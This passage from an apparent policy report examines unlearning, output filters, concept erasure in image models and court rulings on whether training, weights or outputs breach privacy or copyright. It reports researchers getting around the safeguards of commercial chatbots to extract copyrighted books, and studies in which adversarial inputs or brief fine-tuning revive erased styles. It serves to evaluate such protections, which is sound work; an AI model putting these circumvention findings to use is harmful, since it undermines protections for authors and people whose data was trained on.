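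The experiment favoured the attacker in some ways. Wu and colleagues knew how each text began, and both versions started from the same pretrained model. If a developer repeated pretraining as well, the two models would differ in many ways unrelated to the deletion, which would probably make the deleted text harder to recover. But *TRACE* (2026) recovered most of the deleted passages in many tests of weight editing by comparing the old and new weights, without knowing how any passage began.

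A company that hosts its model can limit this risk by withdrawing the old version and guarding its backups. It should also withhold the probabilities the model assigns to each word, since someone who saved the old model's probabilities could compare them with the new model's. A company that has published its weights can do none of this, so a careful deletion draws attention to the text it was meant to protect.

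### Clean weights can still give unwanted answers

Bogen and colleagues argue that even if a company retrains perfectly and destroys every old copy, the new model could still produce the deleted data, because language models generalise. A model trained without the patient's phone number might still produce it by chance, because it was trained on many other numbers. The risk is greater for details that follow a pattern. If everyone at a firm has an email address of the form firstname.lastname@firm.com, the model can infer a deleted address from a colleague's.

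They also describe a more troubling case. A user gives the retrained model public facts about a person, such as her age and address, and the model correctly infers that she has an illness because it has learned from the records of many similar people. Deleting her file didn't prevent this, and the model could have made the same inference if her file had never been in the dataset. Further deletion wouldn't help unless it covered the other people's records too. Users can also put the deleted information back themselves, for example by pasting a document into the prompt.

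The developer therefore has to decide how much to delete, whichever unlearning method it uses. Removing only the patient's own file leaves any news story or forum post that mentions her, but deleting everything about similar patients would make the model worse at medicine.

Removal can still help, even though this argument shows that it doesn't guarantee suitable outputs. A number that the model can only guess is much safer than one it has memorised. Deletion may also matter legally whatever the model outputs, which a later section discusses.

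### When a filter is enough

If the patient mainly wants the chatbot to stop repeating her number, an output filter may serve her better than an edited model. When a company hosts a model, users receive only what its servers send them, so they can't store the model at lower precision or read the activity in its layers. If the company lets them fine-tune the model, the filter can still check its answers. The company can block the number on the day she complains, without damaging the model's other knowledge, and can easily reverse a mistake.

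Filters work best on short, exact strings. Blocking a ten-digit number affects almost nobody else, whereas blocking a name stops the model from discussing anyone who shares it. A filter that searches for sentences from a medical file will miss a diagnosis that the model paraphrases. The company also has to keep some record of what it blocks, as Bogen and colleagues point out, which is awkward when someone has asked for their data to be deleted. It can store a coded fingerprint instead of the number itself, but anyone who stole the list could recover the number by trying all ten billion possibilities, unless a secret key protected the fingerprints.

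Safeguards on hosted models have also failed in practice. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. Counting only long stretches of nearly exact text, they extracted 95.8% of the first *Harry Potter* book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to get around the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1, but Gemini and Grok complied without this. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter.

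Those are the worst cases. The researchers tried 11 books still in copyright, and most of their experiments recovered no more than 10% of a book. They also used different settings for each model, so the percentages aren't a ranking of the companies. All four models are now well over a year old, so the results don't measure current safeguards, but they show that protections at four large companies varied widely in quality, even though all four had reasons to avoid reproducing bestsellers. When the researchers checked again in December 2025, three months after notifying the companies, their method still worked on some of the systems.

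Outsiders can't run such a test for a stranger's medical file, because they don't have the text to compare. A regulator who accepts filters as a remedy would therefore need the company's list of blocked details and permission to test the filters. For a hosted model, a sensible rule might require the company to block a personal detail at once and leave the record containing it out of the training data for its next model.

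Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can no longer rely on a filter to block personal data, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without the filter. The developer can release a corrected version, but nobody has to switch to it. The developer therefore has to search for personal data before release, while it can still retrain the model or decide not to publish it.

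## Can a copied style be kept out or taken out?

A developer can search for a phone number in a dataset before training and in the model's answers afterwards. Such searches can't find a painter's way of applying colour, which appears in every picture the painter made and partly in other people's. Most of the evidence on style comes from image models, and much of it from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model whose weights anyone can download and study.

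### How a name calls up a look

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and removes a little of it at each of about 50 steps until a picture remains. A separate network, the text encoder, turns the user's prompt into lists of numbers, and layers called cross-attention let those numbers influence the picture. The model is trained on captioned pictures. If a painter's name keeps appearing in captions for pictures with swirling skies and thick brushstrokes, the model learns to produce those features when a prompt includes the name.

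At each step, the model predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt (*ε*₁) and once without it (*ε*₀). It then uses

*ε*₀ + *α*(*ε*₁ − *ε*₀)

The term in brackets is the difference the prompt makes, and *α*, often set to 7.5, amplifies it. A few words, such as "in the style of" followed by a name, can therefore change the whole image.

*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) tested how convincing Stable Diffusion's imitations of modern artists are. The researchers showed 13 people five real works by an artist and a sixth picture, and asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the same artist had made the sixth. Genuine works averaged only 3.85. Stable Diffusion's imitations averaged 3.21, slightly above the 3.16 for works by a similar human artist. The researchers saw no direct copies of particular works.

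### Measuring likeness

A panel of people can't judge millions of pictures, so researchers use automatic scores. Early scores compared texture statistics, while later ones used general image encoders such as CLIP, which turns pictures and text into lists of numbers that can be compared. *MegaStyle* (2026) notes that such encoders respond more to what a picture shows than to its style, so two paintings of sunflowers may score as alike even if different artists painted them.

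Somepalli and colleagues tried to correct this in *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models* (2024). They trained an encoder, the Contrastive Style Descriptor (CSD), on about half a million images tagged by artist, medium and movement. CSD turns each picture into a vector of 768 numbers, and the similarity of two pictures is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, with a maximum of 1. CSD has become a common way to score imitation.

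Frochte (2026), in *When Style Similarity Scores Fail*, checked whether a high CSD score for an artist is evidence of that artist's style in particular. For each of 89 artists, he took the median similarity among the artist's own works and subtracted the highest median similarity to any other artist's works. If this gap is negative, the artist's works are more similar to another artist's works than to each other. The works of the Japanese painter Kawanabe Kyōsai have a median similarity of 0.449 to each other and 0.534 to those of Tōshūsai Sharaku, so his gap is −0.085.

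The gap was negative for 20 of the 89 artists. Most of these cases are uncertain because there were only 10 to 27 works per artist, but two larger collections gave similar rates when Frochte matched the number of artists and works. The failures also appeared with generated pictures. He asked four image models to imitate eight artists, and CSD ranked the intended artist first for 88 of the 95 pictures imitating artists with a positive gap, but for only 1 of the 92 imitating artists with a negative gap.

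Adjusting the calculation corrected some of the errors, but no adjustment separated artists from the same tradition, and the same problem occurred with three other encoders. Frochte adds that a negative gap isn't necessarily a mistake, since the work of two painters from one school may really look alike. If a law capped a model's similarity to each artist, a picture in Kyōsai's style could therefore count as breaching the limit for Sharaku. Adding artists to the register would make this worse, because each one is another possible closest match.

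### What the law protects

Copyright generally protects particular works but not styles. An illustrator can sue someone who sells a close copy of her book cover, but usually not someone who paints a new scene in her style. If the first Impressionist had owned the style, other painters would have needed permission to use it. The US Copyright Office acknowledged artists' worries about AI imitation in a 2024 report on digital replicas, but did not recommend new protection for style.

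Artists therefore rely on other claims. Many object that developers copied their works for training, a claim the next section discusses. Others object to the use of their names, since false-endorsement and publicity-rights law can apply when a company trades on someone's reputation. Kelly McKernan, whose style Gandikota and colleagues tested, was one of the artists who sued several image-generation companies in 2023. The judge later allowed a false-endorsement claim against one of them, Midjourney, to proceed over a list of artists whose styles its product could imitate.

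### Training without art

The obvious way to keep a style out of a model is to leave art out of its training data. In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) did this far more thoroughly than any law is likely to require. They built a dataset of 9.1 million photographs, removing any image whose caption mentioned art or which an image encoder scored as close to terms for art. In a sample of 10,000 images, people found 71 that contained artwork, mostly sculptures, installations and logos, and none that contained paintings. Given the sample size, the whole dataset could still include a few thousand paintings, but Stable Diffusion 1.4 was probably trained on well over 100 million images containing art. They also used a text encoder trained only on text, which may have included the word "cubism" but no cubist pictures.

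They then tried to teach the model the styles of 17 artists, using between 9 and 50 paintings for each. They captioned every painting with its content and added the phrase "in the style of V* art", where V* is a made-up word. They trained a small set of extra weights to reproduce the paintings from these captions. A second training goal kept the model's output unchanged when the phrase was missing, so that the style didn't spread to every picture.

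In a survey with 42 participants, 76% of the choices favoured this model's imitations over those Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced from the artist's name alone. The model did about as well as Stable Diffusion with the same kind of extra training. It won only 31.5% of comparisons with the strongest rival, a technique that takes the style from a reference picture and relies on Stable Diffusion's training on art. Ren and colleagues chose artists with distinct styles and picked consistent paintings by hand, so a less recognisable artist's style might be harder to learn. Still, a model can evidently learn a style from about 20 pictures without having trained on paintings before.

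Ren and colleagues see this as good news for artists who want to opt in, because a developer could build an art generator from the work of willing contributors. But they admit that restricting training data may not be enough to protect a style. An artist who opts out of the original dataset has usually put more than 20 pictures online, where anyone can collect them.

### When the names stopped working

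Something similar had already happened outside the laboratory in November 2022, when Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 and users complained that artists' names no longer had much effect. The best-known case was Greg Rutkowski, a Polish fantasy illustrator whose name had been one of the most popular in prompts. The company said it had not filtered out particular artists, but it had replaced OpenAI's text encoder with one trained on different data, which apparently recognized fewer artists' names. The most likely explanation is that the model had lost the link between an artist's name and style, while much of the art remained in its training data.

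Users responded by training on Rutkowski's pictures and sharing small add-on files that brought the style back. Anyone who downloaded such a file could imitate him without doing any training.

Stability AI filtered sexual images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, but this only partly worked. Gandikota and colleagues ran 4,703 test prompts and counted 796 images with exposed body parts from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0. Nudity is much easier to recognise than a painter's style, so a filter for style would probably miss more.

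### What a rule on training data can achieve

A rule that bans training on an artist's works without permission can still be worthwhile. An inspector can check compliance by searching the dataset for known pictures, and the rule upholds the artist's refusal whatever the model later produces. It also makes casual imitation harder, because users can't call up the style just by typing a name the model never learned, and many of them won't bother to collect and caption 20 paintings instead.

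Even under the rule, the model may still be able to imitate the artist. Filtering out a novel works well, as the tests of Phi 4 showed, because a model can't reconstruct 300 pages that weren't in its training data. But a model can learn Van Gogh's style from imitations and from pictures by painters he influenced, and a user can still teach it the style afterwards. A law meant to prevent imitation would therefore have to cover the people who fine-tune models and the websites that host their add-on files, or what users do with the pictures.

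### Erasing a style, step by step

If a model has already learned a style, the developer can try concept erasure, the image-model counterpart of the unlearning methods in the previous section. The method of Gandikota and colleagues needs only the artist's name:

1. The developer makes two copies of the model, freezes one and trains the other.
2. The copy in training starts to draw a picture from the artist's name and stops partway, leaving a half-finished, noisy image.
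3. The frozen copy predicts the noise in that image with the name (*ε*₁) and without it (*ε*₀). The difference is what the name contributes.
4. The developer trains the other copy to answer the name with *ε*₀ − *η*(*ε*₁ − *ε*₀), where *η* sets the strength of the erasure.
5. The developer repeats this 1,000 times with different half-finished images.

Suppose each prediction is a single number, and the frozen original model predicts 5 without the name and 7 with it. If *η* is 1, the edited model learns to predict 3 with the name. When generating a picture with *α* at 7.5, the original model uses 5 + 7.5 × 2 = 20 and the edited model uses 5 − 7.5 × 2 = −10, so the name now moves the picture away from the style by as much as it used to move it closer.

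The developer also has to choose which weights to change. When Gandikota and colleagues changed layers outside cross-attention, traces of Van Gogh also disappeared from pictures in other artists' styles. Changing only the cross-attention layers confined most of the effect to prompts that named him, so they recommend this for removing artists' styles. In their survey, it cut the average rating of the imitations from 3.21 to 1.12. Two methods that steer the model while it generates an image, without changing its weights, cut the rating only to 2.00 and 2.22.

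They described the removal as permanent and thought users couldn't get around it even with access to the weights. Later tests contradict this, and the choice of which layers to edit helps explain why. A developer who mainly edits how the model responds to a name may leave most of the model's ability to draw the style intact.

### Damage to other artists

Erasing one artist's style from a model can change how it imitates others. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) found marked shifts in the styles of other artists, with those close to the target at greatest risk. The same happens with subjects that are easier to check, such as dog breeds. When Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026) erased one breed with ten methods in *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, the models' accuracy on other breeds fell from 100% to between 42% and 79%.

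Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026) argue in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* that erasing one artist's style harms others because artists share features. The internal signal for "Van Gogh" includes brushwork and colour that the model also uses for Monet, so subtracting all of it harms both. Their method records the signals for a set of artists to keep and subtracts mainly what is distinctive about the target. They measured the side effects with FID, which compares two sets of pictures and is 0 when they match statistically. After they erased Van Gogh, the FID for Caravaggio was 4.80, compared with 6.84 for the method they built on, and for Picasso it was 5.86 against 6.82. The score for Andy Warhol was slightly worse, at 8.59 against 8.36. These disturbances are small compared with those from removing Picasso with a simple instruction to avoid him, which gave several other artists scores above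 90.

A developer who honours removal requests will soon have many artists to erase. In *Semantic Surgery*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared methods for erasing 100 artists while keeping 100 others. The table gives CLIP scores, which measure how well the pictures match their prompts. A good method lowers the score in the first column and leaves the other two unchanged.

| Method | Erased artists | Kept artists | Ordinary captions |
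|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 29.63 | 28.90 | 31.34 |
| Gandikota and colleagues, cross-attention only | 20.89 | 21.21 | 29.52 |
| UCE, which edits the weights with a formula | 21.35 | 26.32 | 19.17 |
| MACE, which trains a small module per artist | 22.59 | 28.58 | 29.51 |
| Semantic Surgery | 20.75 | 28.84 | 31.34 |

With 100 names to erase, the method of Gandikota and colleagues degraded the styles of the artists it was supposed to keep almost as much as those it was supposed to erase. UCE preserved most of the kept styles but badly damaged the model's response to ordinary captions. These figures call for some caution because CLIP measures style poorly and published results conflict. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (Tian, Nan and colleagues, 2025) gives the same score as Xiong and colleagues for the artists erased by Gandikota's method, but it gives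 28.90 for the kept artists, where Xiong and colleagues give 21.21.

MACE scores well in the table, but Tian and colleagues found that after it had erased 100 artists, a face detector recognised only 11% of the model's pictures of celebrities, down from 89%. A developer who tested only the other artists would have missed this damage, which resembles the hidden damage to unrelated people in text models. Anyone who checks an erasure therefore has to test much more than the neighbouring styles.

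Semantic Surgery did best in the table because it doesn't change the model's weights. It estimates whether the prompt refers to a listed artist and, if so, subtracts that artist's signal before the model starts generating the image. Other prompts pass through almost unchanged. Tian and colleagues use a similar check and report almost no side effects. Like output filters, both methods work only while the company hosts the model.

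### How often erased styles return

A model that has had an artist's style erased usually passes the obvious test, producing something else when someone types the artist's name. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) examined whether such models had lost the ability to draw the erased subject or had only been steered away from it. They tested seven erasure methods on ten kinds of object and three art styles, and averaged the results.

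With ordinary prompts, the erased subject appeared in at most 4.4% of pictures. When a program searched for an input that would bring it back, the rate rose to 71% for UCE and 66% for Gandikota's cross-attention method. Two methods that did more damage to the model held the rate to about 6% or less, but their accuracy on unrelated subjects was only about 52%, compared with 75% for UCE. Another method resisted the search, but a model treated with it could still fill in a recognisable *Starry Night* when given the painting with a piece missing.

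Results for Van Gogh alone are similar. *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight earlier methods for removing his style from a model. After removal, a classifier recognised the style in between 0% and 42% of pictures made from ordinary prompts. A test that uses images instead of words recovered it in 46% to 74% of cases, compared with 76% for the unedited model. The two methods that scored 0% on ordinary prompts scored 46% and 68% on this test. The new method in *VisualErase* trains the model to turn Van Gogh's pictures into realistic ones, with or without a prompt, and scored 0% on this test and six others. These tests look for inputs that revive the style and don't involve further training, which has undone many earlier erasures.

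*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) tested whether further training would bring back an erased style. The researchers took six models from which different methods had erased Van Gogh's style and retrained each for 100 steps, on one picture at a time. The style then appeared in more than 80% of test pictures from five of the models, including every picture from the model edited with the researchers' own method, and in 27.5% of those from the sixth. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) reports that retraining sometimes made an erased style stronger than it had been originally.

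Styles may also return by accident. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) took models that had undergone erasure and fine-tuned them on four photographs of a dog, a common way to personalise an image generator. They had erased Van Gogh's style as well as other subjects, but their most detailed results are for guns. With one of Gandikota's methods, the basic measure of how often guns reappeared rose from 2% to 24% after the dog training. Li and colleagues reduced this to 6% with a method that avoids editing the parts of the model that fine-tuning tends to preserve. They say that no method that edits the weights, including theirs, can guarantee that a model won't relearn something when someone deliberately teaches it.

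So erasure is most useful for a hosted model. If users can download the model, erasure mostly delays a determined user by the length of a short fine-tuning job.

### Refusing to imitate living artists

A company that hosts its model can also refuse requests for a particular style. When OpenAI added image generation to GPT-4o in March 2025, it trained the system to decline prompts for the style of an individual living artist. Within days, users had filled social media with family photographs redrawn in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio. OpenAI explained that it allowed broader studio styles. Hayao Miyazaki, the director most closely associated with Ghibli's look, was alive at the time, so the distinction between an artist's style and a studio's was hard to maintain in practice.

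A block on names also doesn't stop users who describe the style instead, listing its palette, brushwork and usual subjects. It does nothing for the heirs of an artist who died recently, even though copyright typically lasts for decades after death. It can also inconvenience legitimate users, such as a teacher preparing a lesson or the artist herself.

Erasure can also fail when a user edits an existing picture. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *ACE*, point out that most erasure methods react to the name of the erased subject. After one method had removed the cartoon character Pikachu from a model, a user could still upload a picture of Pikachu and ask the model to add sunglasses, because the request didn't name Pikachu. Someone could do the same with an illustrator's drawing. Wang and colleagues trained a model to steer away from the subject whatever the prompt says, and this worked better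 in tests, which were mainly on cartoon characters.

The company could instead inspect each finished picture and block those too close to a protected artist's style. It would depend on scores like CSD, which misidentify about one artist in five. Tightening the threshold to catch more imitations would also block honest work by artists of the same school.

### Why a style is harder to control than a phone number

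An inspector can check whether a model has printed a particular phone number by comparing digits. Style is harder to judge. When people rated it, they gave genuine works an average of only 3.85 out of 5, and the automatic scores are worse at telling similar artists apart. A regulator would have to set a limit on similarity before anyone could check compliance, and reasonable experts might disagree about the same picture.

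Early checks are also weaker for styles. If a checkpoint reproduces a patient's record, the developer can remove that record, but if it draws swirling skies when given Van Gogh's name, the developer can't easily tell which pictures taught it to. Gandikota and colleagues note that standard unlearning depends on identifying the training data responsible, whereas a style may come from a large and unknown part of the dataset. A check that finds no copied style would also offer little assurance, because the art-free model couldn't draw in any painter's style until the researchers gave it about 20 examples.

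The most important difference between a phone number and a published style is that only the number can be secret. If a developer retrains a model without the patient's number, a stranger who downloads the model has nowhere to look the number up, so the removal protects her. An artist's published pictures remain available to anyone who wants to train a model on them again, so even perfect removal would last only until someone did. Early intervention is therefore much more valuable for personal data than for style. A government can still forbid developers to train on an artist's work without consent, but to limit imitation itself, it will have to do most of the enforcement after release, against people who sell the results or pass them off as the artist's own.

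## Is the legal wrong in the training, the model or the output?

Suppose a company trains a chatbot on a hospital's leaked files, and the chatbot later prints a patient's phone number. The legal wrong could lie in the training, the output or the model itself. If training on the files was unlawful, a regulator can act before release, even if the chatbot never prints the number. If only printing the number is unlawful, the regulator has to wait until someone uses the model. If the model's weights count as a copy of the files, or as the patient's personal data, the breach lasts as long as anyone keeps the weights, and a second hospital that only downloaded the model may also be in breach.

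The answer also affects which country can act, because a company can train a model in one country, store it in another and serve users in a third. Courts and regulators disagree most sharply about the model's weights.

### When a model counts as personal data

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), covers personal data but not anonymous data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, explained how this applies to AI in Opinion 28/2024. It adopted the opinion in December 2024 at the request of Ireland's regulator. Regulators have to judge case by case whether a model is anonymous, according to SCL's *EDPB issues opinion on AI models* (2024).

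A model passes the Board's test only if two risks are insignificant: that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, and that a user could get such data through prompts, on purpose or by accident. The regulator considers every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A model might therefore pass while its developer hosts it but fail once the weights are public, because outsiders can then try many more ways to extract the data.

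The anonymity test is hard to pass. Even VaultGemma might not count as anonymous, since outside researchers extracted a few verifiable personal details from it despite its differential privacy. A developer also can't pass by reporting that its own prompts extracted no personal data. The European Data Protection Board expects records of how the developer chose and cleaned the data, how it trained the model, and which attacks it tried. A company that can't produce them may have broken its duty to show compliance. The records have to come from the development phase, which the Board takes to include every stage before deployment, according to CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*.

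The Board then asked what happens when a developer has trained a model unlawfully, and set out three scenarios:

1. The model still contains personal data, and the developer uses it. The regulator decides whether training and use have separate purposes, and how far the fault in the training makes the use unlawful too. IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* emphasises how much discretion this leaves to national regulators.
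2. The model still contains personal data, and another organisation uses it. The regulator asks whether that organisation made a suitable check first, for instance of where the data came from and whether any authority had ruled against the developer.
3. The developer makes the model anonymous before anyone deploys it. The GDPR then no longer applies to running the model, and the unlawful training doesn't affect later use. The regulator can still penalise the training.

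In the second scenario, a duty about training falls on a hospital that had no part in it. Simmons & Simmons' *Do LLMs actually store data?* says such a check would take considerable effort, and it may be impossible if the developer describes its data in two sentences. The third scenario seems to reward a company for cleaning up late, but a developer would have trouble meeting the test by editing weights, because most of the weight-editing methods described earlier leave knowledge that a determined person can recover.

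### The Hamburg view

Hamburg's data protection authority had reached nearly the opposite conclusion five months earlier. Its *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) argued that a language model holds fragments of words and the mathematical relations between them, with no records about people. Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024) quotes a passage saying that a trained model "lacks the necessary direct, targeted association to individuals".

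If the Hamburg data protection authority is right, storing a model is not processing personal data, and nobody can demand a correction or deletion in the weights. Digital Policy Alert's *Published HmbBfDI position* notes that people can still make such demands about a chatbot's inputs and outputs. The authority also accepts that training on personal data must comply with the GDPR, but in its view a breach during training doesn't make it unlawful for someone else to use the model.

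The Hamburg authority's argument about fragments would also apply to ordinary files, because a computer stores every document as numbers, and nobody thinks a medical file stops being personal data for that reason. If a model completes "My phone number is" with the right digits every time, the link to the number's owner is direct enough for a stranger to call her. The authority's argument is stronger when personal data comes out only after an elaborate attack, because the GDPR disregards methods that nobody is reasonably likely to use.

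The disagreement matters most for downloaded models. Under both views, the patient can object when a hosted chatbot prints her number. But if a hospital runs a downloaded model and has never seen it print anything personal, the hospital has no duties regarding the weights under the Hamburg view, while under the Board's view it must check how the developer trained the model. National regulators are expected to follow the Board, but Germany hasn't treated the question as settled. Its federal regulator (BfDI) ran a consultation on personal data in AI models in the summer of 2025.

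Later guidance and proposals have moved towards accepting less than full removal. France's regulator, CNIL, advised in 2025 that a developer who receives a valid deletion request should retrain the model if the effort is proportionate, and could otherwise rely on robust output filters. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus package, proposed in November 2025, would amend the GDPR so that developing AI can be a "legitimate interest", one of the grounds for using personal data without consent. A developer who finds sensitive data, such as health records, in a dataset or a model would have to remove it or, if that took disproportionate effort, stop it from reaching outputs.

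The same package would narrow the definition of personal data, so that information isn't personal for an organisation that can't reasonably identify the people concerned. This could bring the law closer to the Hamburg view, at least for a hospital with no practical way to extract names from a model it has downloaded. In early 2026 the Board and the EU's data protection supervisor urged lawmakers to reject the change.

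### What the copyright courts have decided

Copyright law gives an author the exclusive right to make copies, with exceptions. In the United States, the main exception is fair use, under which a court weighs the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount taken and the effect on the market. The EU has a narrower exception for text and data mining, which lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for automated analysis, unless the use is commercial and the owner has opted out.

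The table shows the rulings that bear most directly on where the wrong lies. It covers copyright only.

| Case | Training | Weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bartz v Anthropic* (California, June 2025) | Lawful, but keeping pirated books was not | No ruling | Not at issue |
| *Getty Images v Stability AI* (London, November 2025) | Claim withdrawn | Not an infringing copy | Claim withdrawn |
| *GEMA v OpenAI* (Munich, November 2025) | No separate ruling | Infringing copy | Infringing |
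| *GEMA v Suno* (Munich, July 2026) | Unlawful under US law | Infringing copy | Infringing |
| *Thomson Reuters v Ross* (US appeals court, September 2026) | Unlawful | No ruling | Not at issue |

The picture agency Getty Images sued the company behind Stable Diffusion in London. During the trial, it dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK (Tobitt, 2025). That left a claim that the model was an "infringing copy" that the company had brought into the country.

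The judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that something intangible could be an infringing copy, but only if it contained a copy at some point. Barry Sookman's *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (2025) quotes her reasoning. The developer had copied the pictures while making the model, but that wasn't enough because the weights never stored any copies.

The judge gave Getty permission to appeal, and the case reached the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. Getty argues that something can legally be an "infringing copy" without containing a copy of the work. Even if Getty wins, the result may be narrow, because only people who download the model bring its weights into the UK (Taylor Wessing, 2026). Those who use the web version send prompts to servers abroad, so a company could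 probably avoid liability by hosting its model outside the country.

A week after the London judgment, the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and composers, had shown that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of the lyrics to nine well-known songs in answer to simple questions. The court held that both the answers and the storage of the lyrics in the model's weights were unlawful, as CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* explains. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending before the higher court in Munich.

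These decisions conflict less than the headlines suggested. The Munich case involved a model that could reproduce song lyrics, while the London judge found that Stable Diffusion stored none of Getty's pictures. She might have decided differently if the model had memorised them. Critics of the Munich ruling object to its reasoning. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* argues that a saved model is a huge matrix of numbers in which nobody can look up a song, and distinguishes the model from the ordinary copies that a developer makes when collecting the data.

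Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, expect US courts to take a functional approach, in which a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. They think this is the most likely reading of current law, though they find it unsatisfying as policy. Under this approach, Llama 3.1 would contain the first *Harry Potter* book but almost none of *Sandman Slim*. The same weights would infringe some authors' copyrights but not others', and nobody could tell whose without testing the model on each book. Lemley has represented AI companies in several copyright lawsuits, including *Bartz*, though he says he had no such clients by July 2026.

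### Songs inside a music generator

The Munich court went further in July 2026, ruling largely in GEMA's favour against Suno, a US company that generates songs from short prompts. Suno can still appeal the judgment, which Conventus Law describes in detail. GEMA typed in the lyrics, title and style of six compositions, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young", and Suno's model produced their melodies. Lyrics affect which syllables fall on a strong beat, but the same words could go with a completely different tune. The court concluded that the tunes must have come from the model.

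Suno replied that its weights couldn't hold even 1% of the training data. The judges considered this irrelevant because GEMA claimed only that the model had memorised six songs, which probably appeared many times in the data. They also relaxed the standard they had used against OpenAI, saying that a model doesn't need to hold an exact copy. They compared the weights to an MP3 file, which discards detail that listeners don't notice.

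The weak point in the evidence is that GEMA repeated each prompt between 4 and 176 times. If a prompt produces the melody once in 176 attempts, someone who tries it ten times has about a 5% chance of getting it. By the stricter definition of "extractable" that Cooper and colleagues propose, 176 attempts may be too many. The court answered that repeating a prompt doesn't steer the model, because the weights and the probabilities stay the same. But it did reject one of GEMA's claims because users who might need 176 attempts can't call up a song at a time of their choosing.

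The court's passage on the exception for text and data mining matters most for the timing of rules. The court said the exception covers the copies a developer needs for analysing works, but not songs that end up in the weights. It added that if developers currently have no way to prevent memorisation, the exception doesn't cover training on protected works at all. Filtering, deduplication and the goldfish loss reduce memorisation but don't rule it out. Taken literally, the court's condition would therefore require a licence before almost any large training run on protected works, which is about as early as a copyright rule can apply.

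The judgment also shows that training and output are hard to separate. A special rule for collecting societies allowed the Munich court to judge Suno's training in the United States, under US law. The court rejected fair use partly because the model's outputs reproduced songs from its training data. It distinguished *Bartz* and another Californian ruling, *Kadrey v Meta*, where judges had found training on books to be fair use and the outputs had not reproduced the books. On this reasoning, a developer can't be sure whether its training is lawful until it knows what the finished model will reproduce, and early checkpoints reveal only part of that.

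### Training cases in the United States and an opinion in Luxembourg

US law on training is unsettled too. The judge in *Kadrey* stressed that the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their books, so plaintiffs with better evidence might win. In *Thomson Reuters v Ross*, the start-up Ross had copied Thomson Reuters' summaries of legal points to train a competing legal research tool. Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects 'fair use' defense over AI training* (2026) reports that the appeals court upheld the ruling against Ross. The wrong was complete once Ross had copied the summaries, regardless of what its tool later displayed.

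But a tool for searching court decisions is very different from a chatbot, and the leading case on chatbots is still undecided. In November 2026, authors and newspapers were arguing with OpenAI about fair use (Cooke, 2026, *Music industry intervenes in Open AI's big legal battle with newspapers*). Lemley and Cooper count more than a hundred pending US copyright lawsuits over generative AI, most of them about training.

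*Like Company v Google* is the first generative AI case before the Court of Justice of the European Union. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, complains that Google used its news articles to train Gemini and that the chatbot repeated them to users. On 3 November 2026 the court's adviser, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, gave his opinion, which doesn't bind the judges. The court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), summarises the opinion.

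Szpunar advises the judges not to answer the questions about training, because nothing shows that Google trained Gemini on these articles. He adds that the exception for text and data mining generally permits training on protected works, a view much more favourable to developers than the Munich court's condition. But he warns in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional. If the judges take his advice, they will leave the matter for another case, possibly the dispute about the image dataset LAION before Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

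He wants the judges to concentrate on answers for which Gemini fetches an article from the web while the user waits. They would consider whether the chatbot got the article unlawfully, for instance by bypassing a paywall, and whether the answer only reports the facts, which anyone may do, or repeats the article's wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. The company that runs the chatbot would be responsible if such copying is inherent in its business model, or if it hasn't taken credible and effective steps to prevent it. Inspecting the model's weights would reveal none of this, so such a rule has to apply to how the model is used.

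### Orders to destroy models

For several years, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has made companies delete models. Its orders treat a model as the product of the legal wrong, so the agency doesn't have to prove that the weights contain anyone's data.

Everalbum ran a photo storage app and used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. The FTC accused it of misleading users about the feature and of keeping photos after people had closed their accounts. Under a 2021 settlement, the company had to delete the photos and any models or algorithms it had developed with them, even in part. In 2022, WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to pay $1.5 million and destroy algorithms derived from data that its diet app had collected from children without their parents' consent. Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, had used facial recognition to look for shoplifters,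 and the system wrongly flagged customers. Its 2023 settlement banned it for five years from using the technology for security, and required it to delete the images it had collected and any models built from them.

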